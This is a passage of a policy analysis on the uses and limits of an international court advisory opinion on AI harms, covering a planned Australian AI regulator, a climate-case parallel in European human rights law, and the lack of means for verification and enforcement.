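- **Regulators.** Australia plans to bring in a bill in 2027 that would make AI companies report breaches and would set up a safety regulator. The government's review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its own model. An opinion would help Australia to defend such rules if another government called them a barrier to trade. WTO judges have already accepted that a state protecting health may rely on a respected minority of scientists.
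- **Domestic courts.** Judges who hesitate to run foreign policy may be readier to enforce their own government's duty to protect its people. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated human rights by doing too little about climate change. Lawyers could bring a similar claim over AI in Europe, and an opinion would give them better arguments about what care requires.

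An advisory opinion would not reveal whether a company is secretly training a dangerous system. The Court has no inspectors, and its opinions cannot give outsiders access to a data centre. Verification would need an agency with access to developers, which states would have to agree to create. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing billions of its own training and evaluation runs, which no outside body could have done without the company's records.

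The Court also could not enforce its answer. The General Assembly could call on governments to regulate AI, and governments that already do so would vote in favour. In the Security Council, the United States, China and Russia could each veto any measure against themselves.

An advisory opinion would leave the leading AI states bound only by the law that already binds them, and holding them accountable for breaking it would be difficult. Australia accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, but the United States does not. Even if an opinion fully supported Australia's complaint, Australia could sue the United States over the next breach only if a treaty between them covered it.
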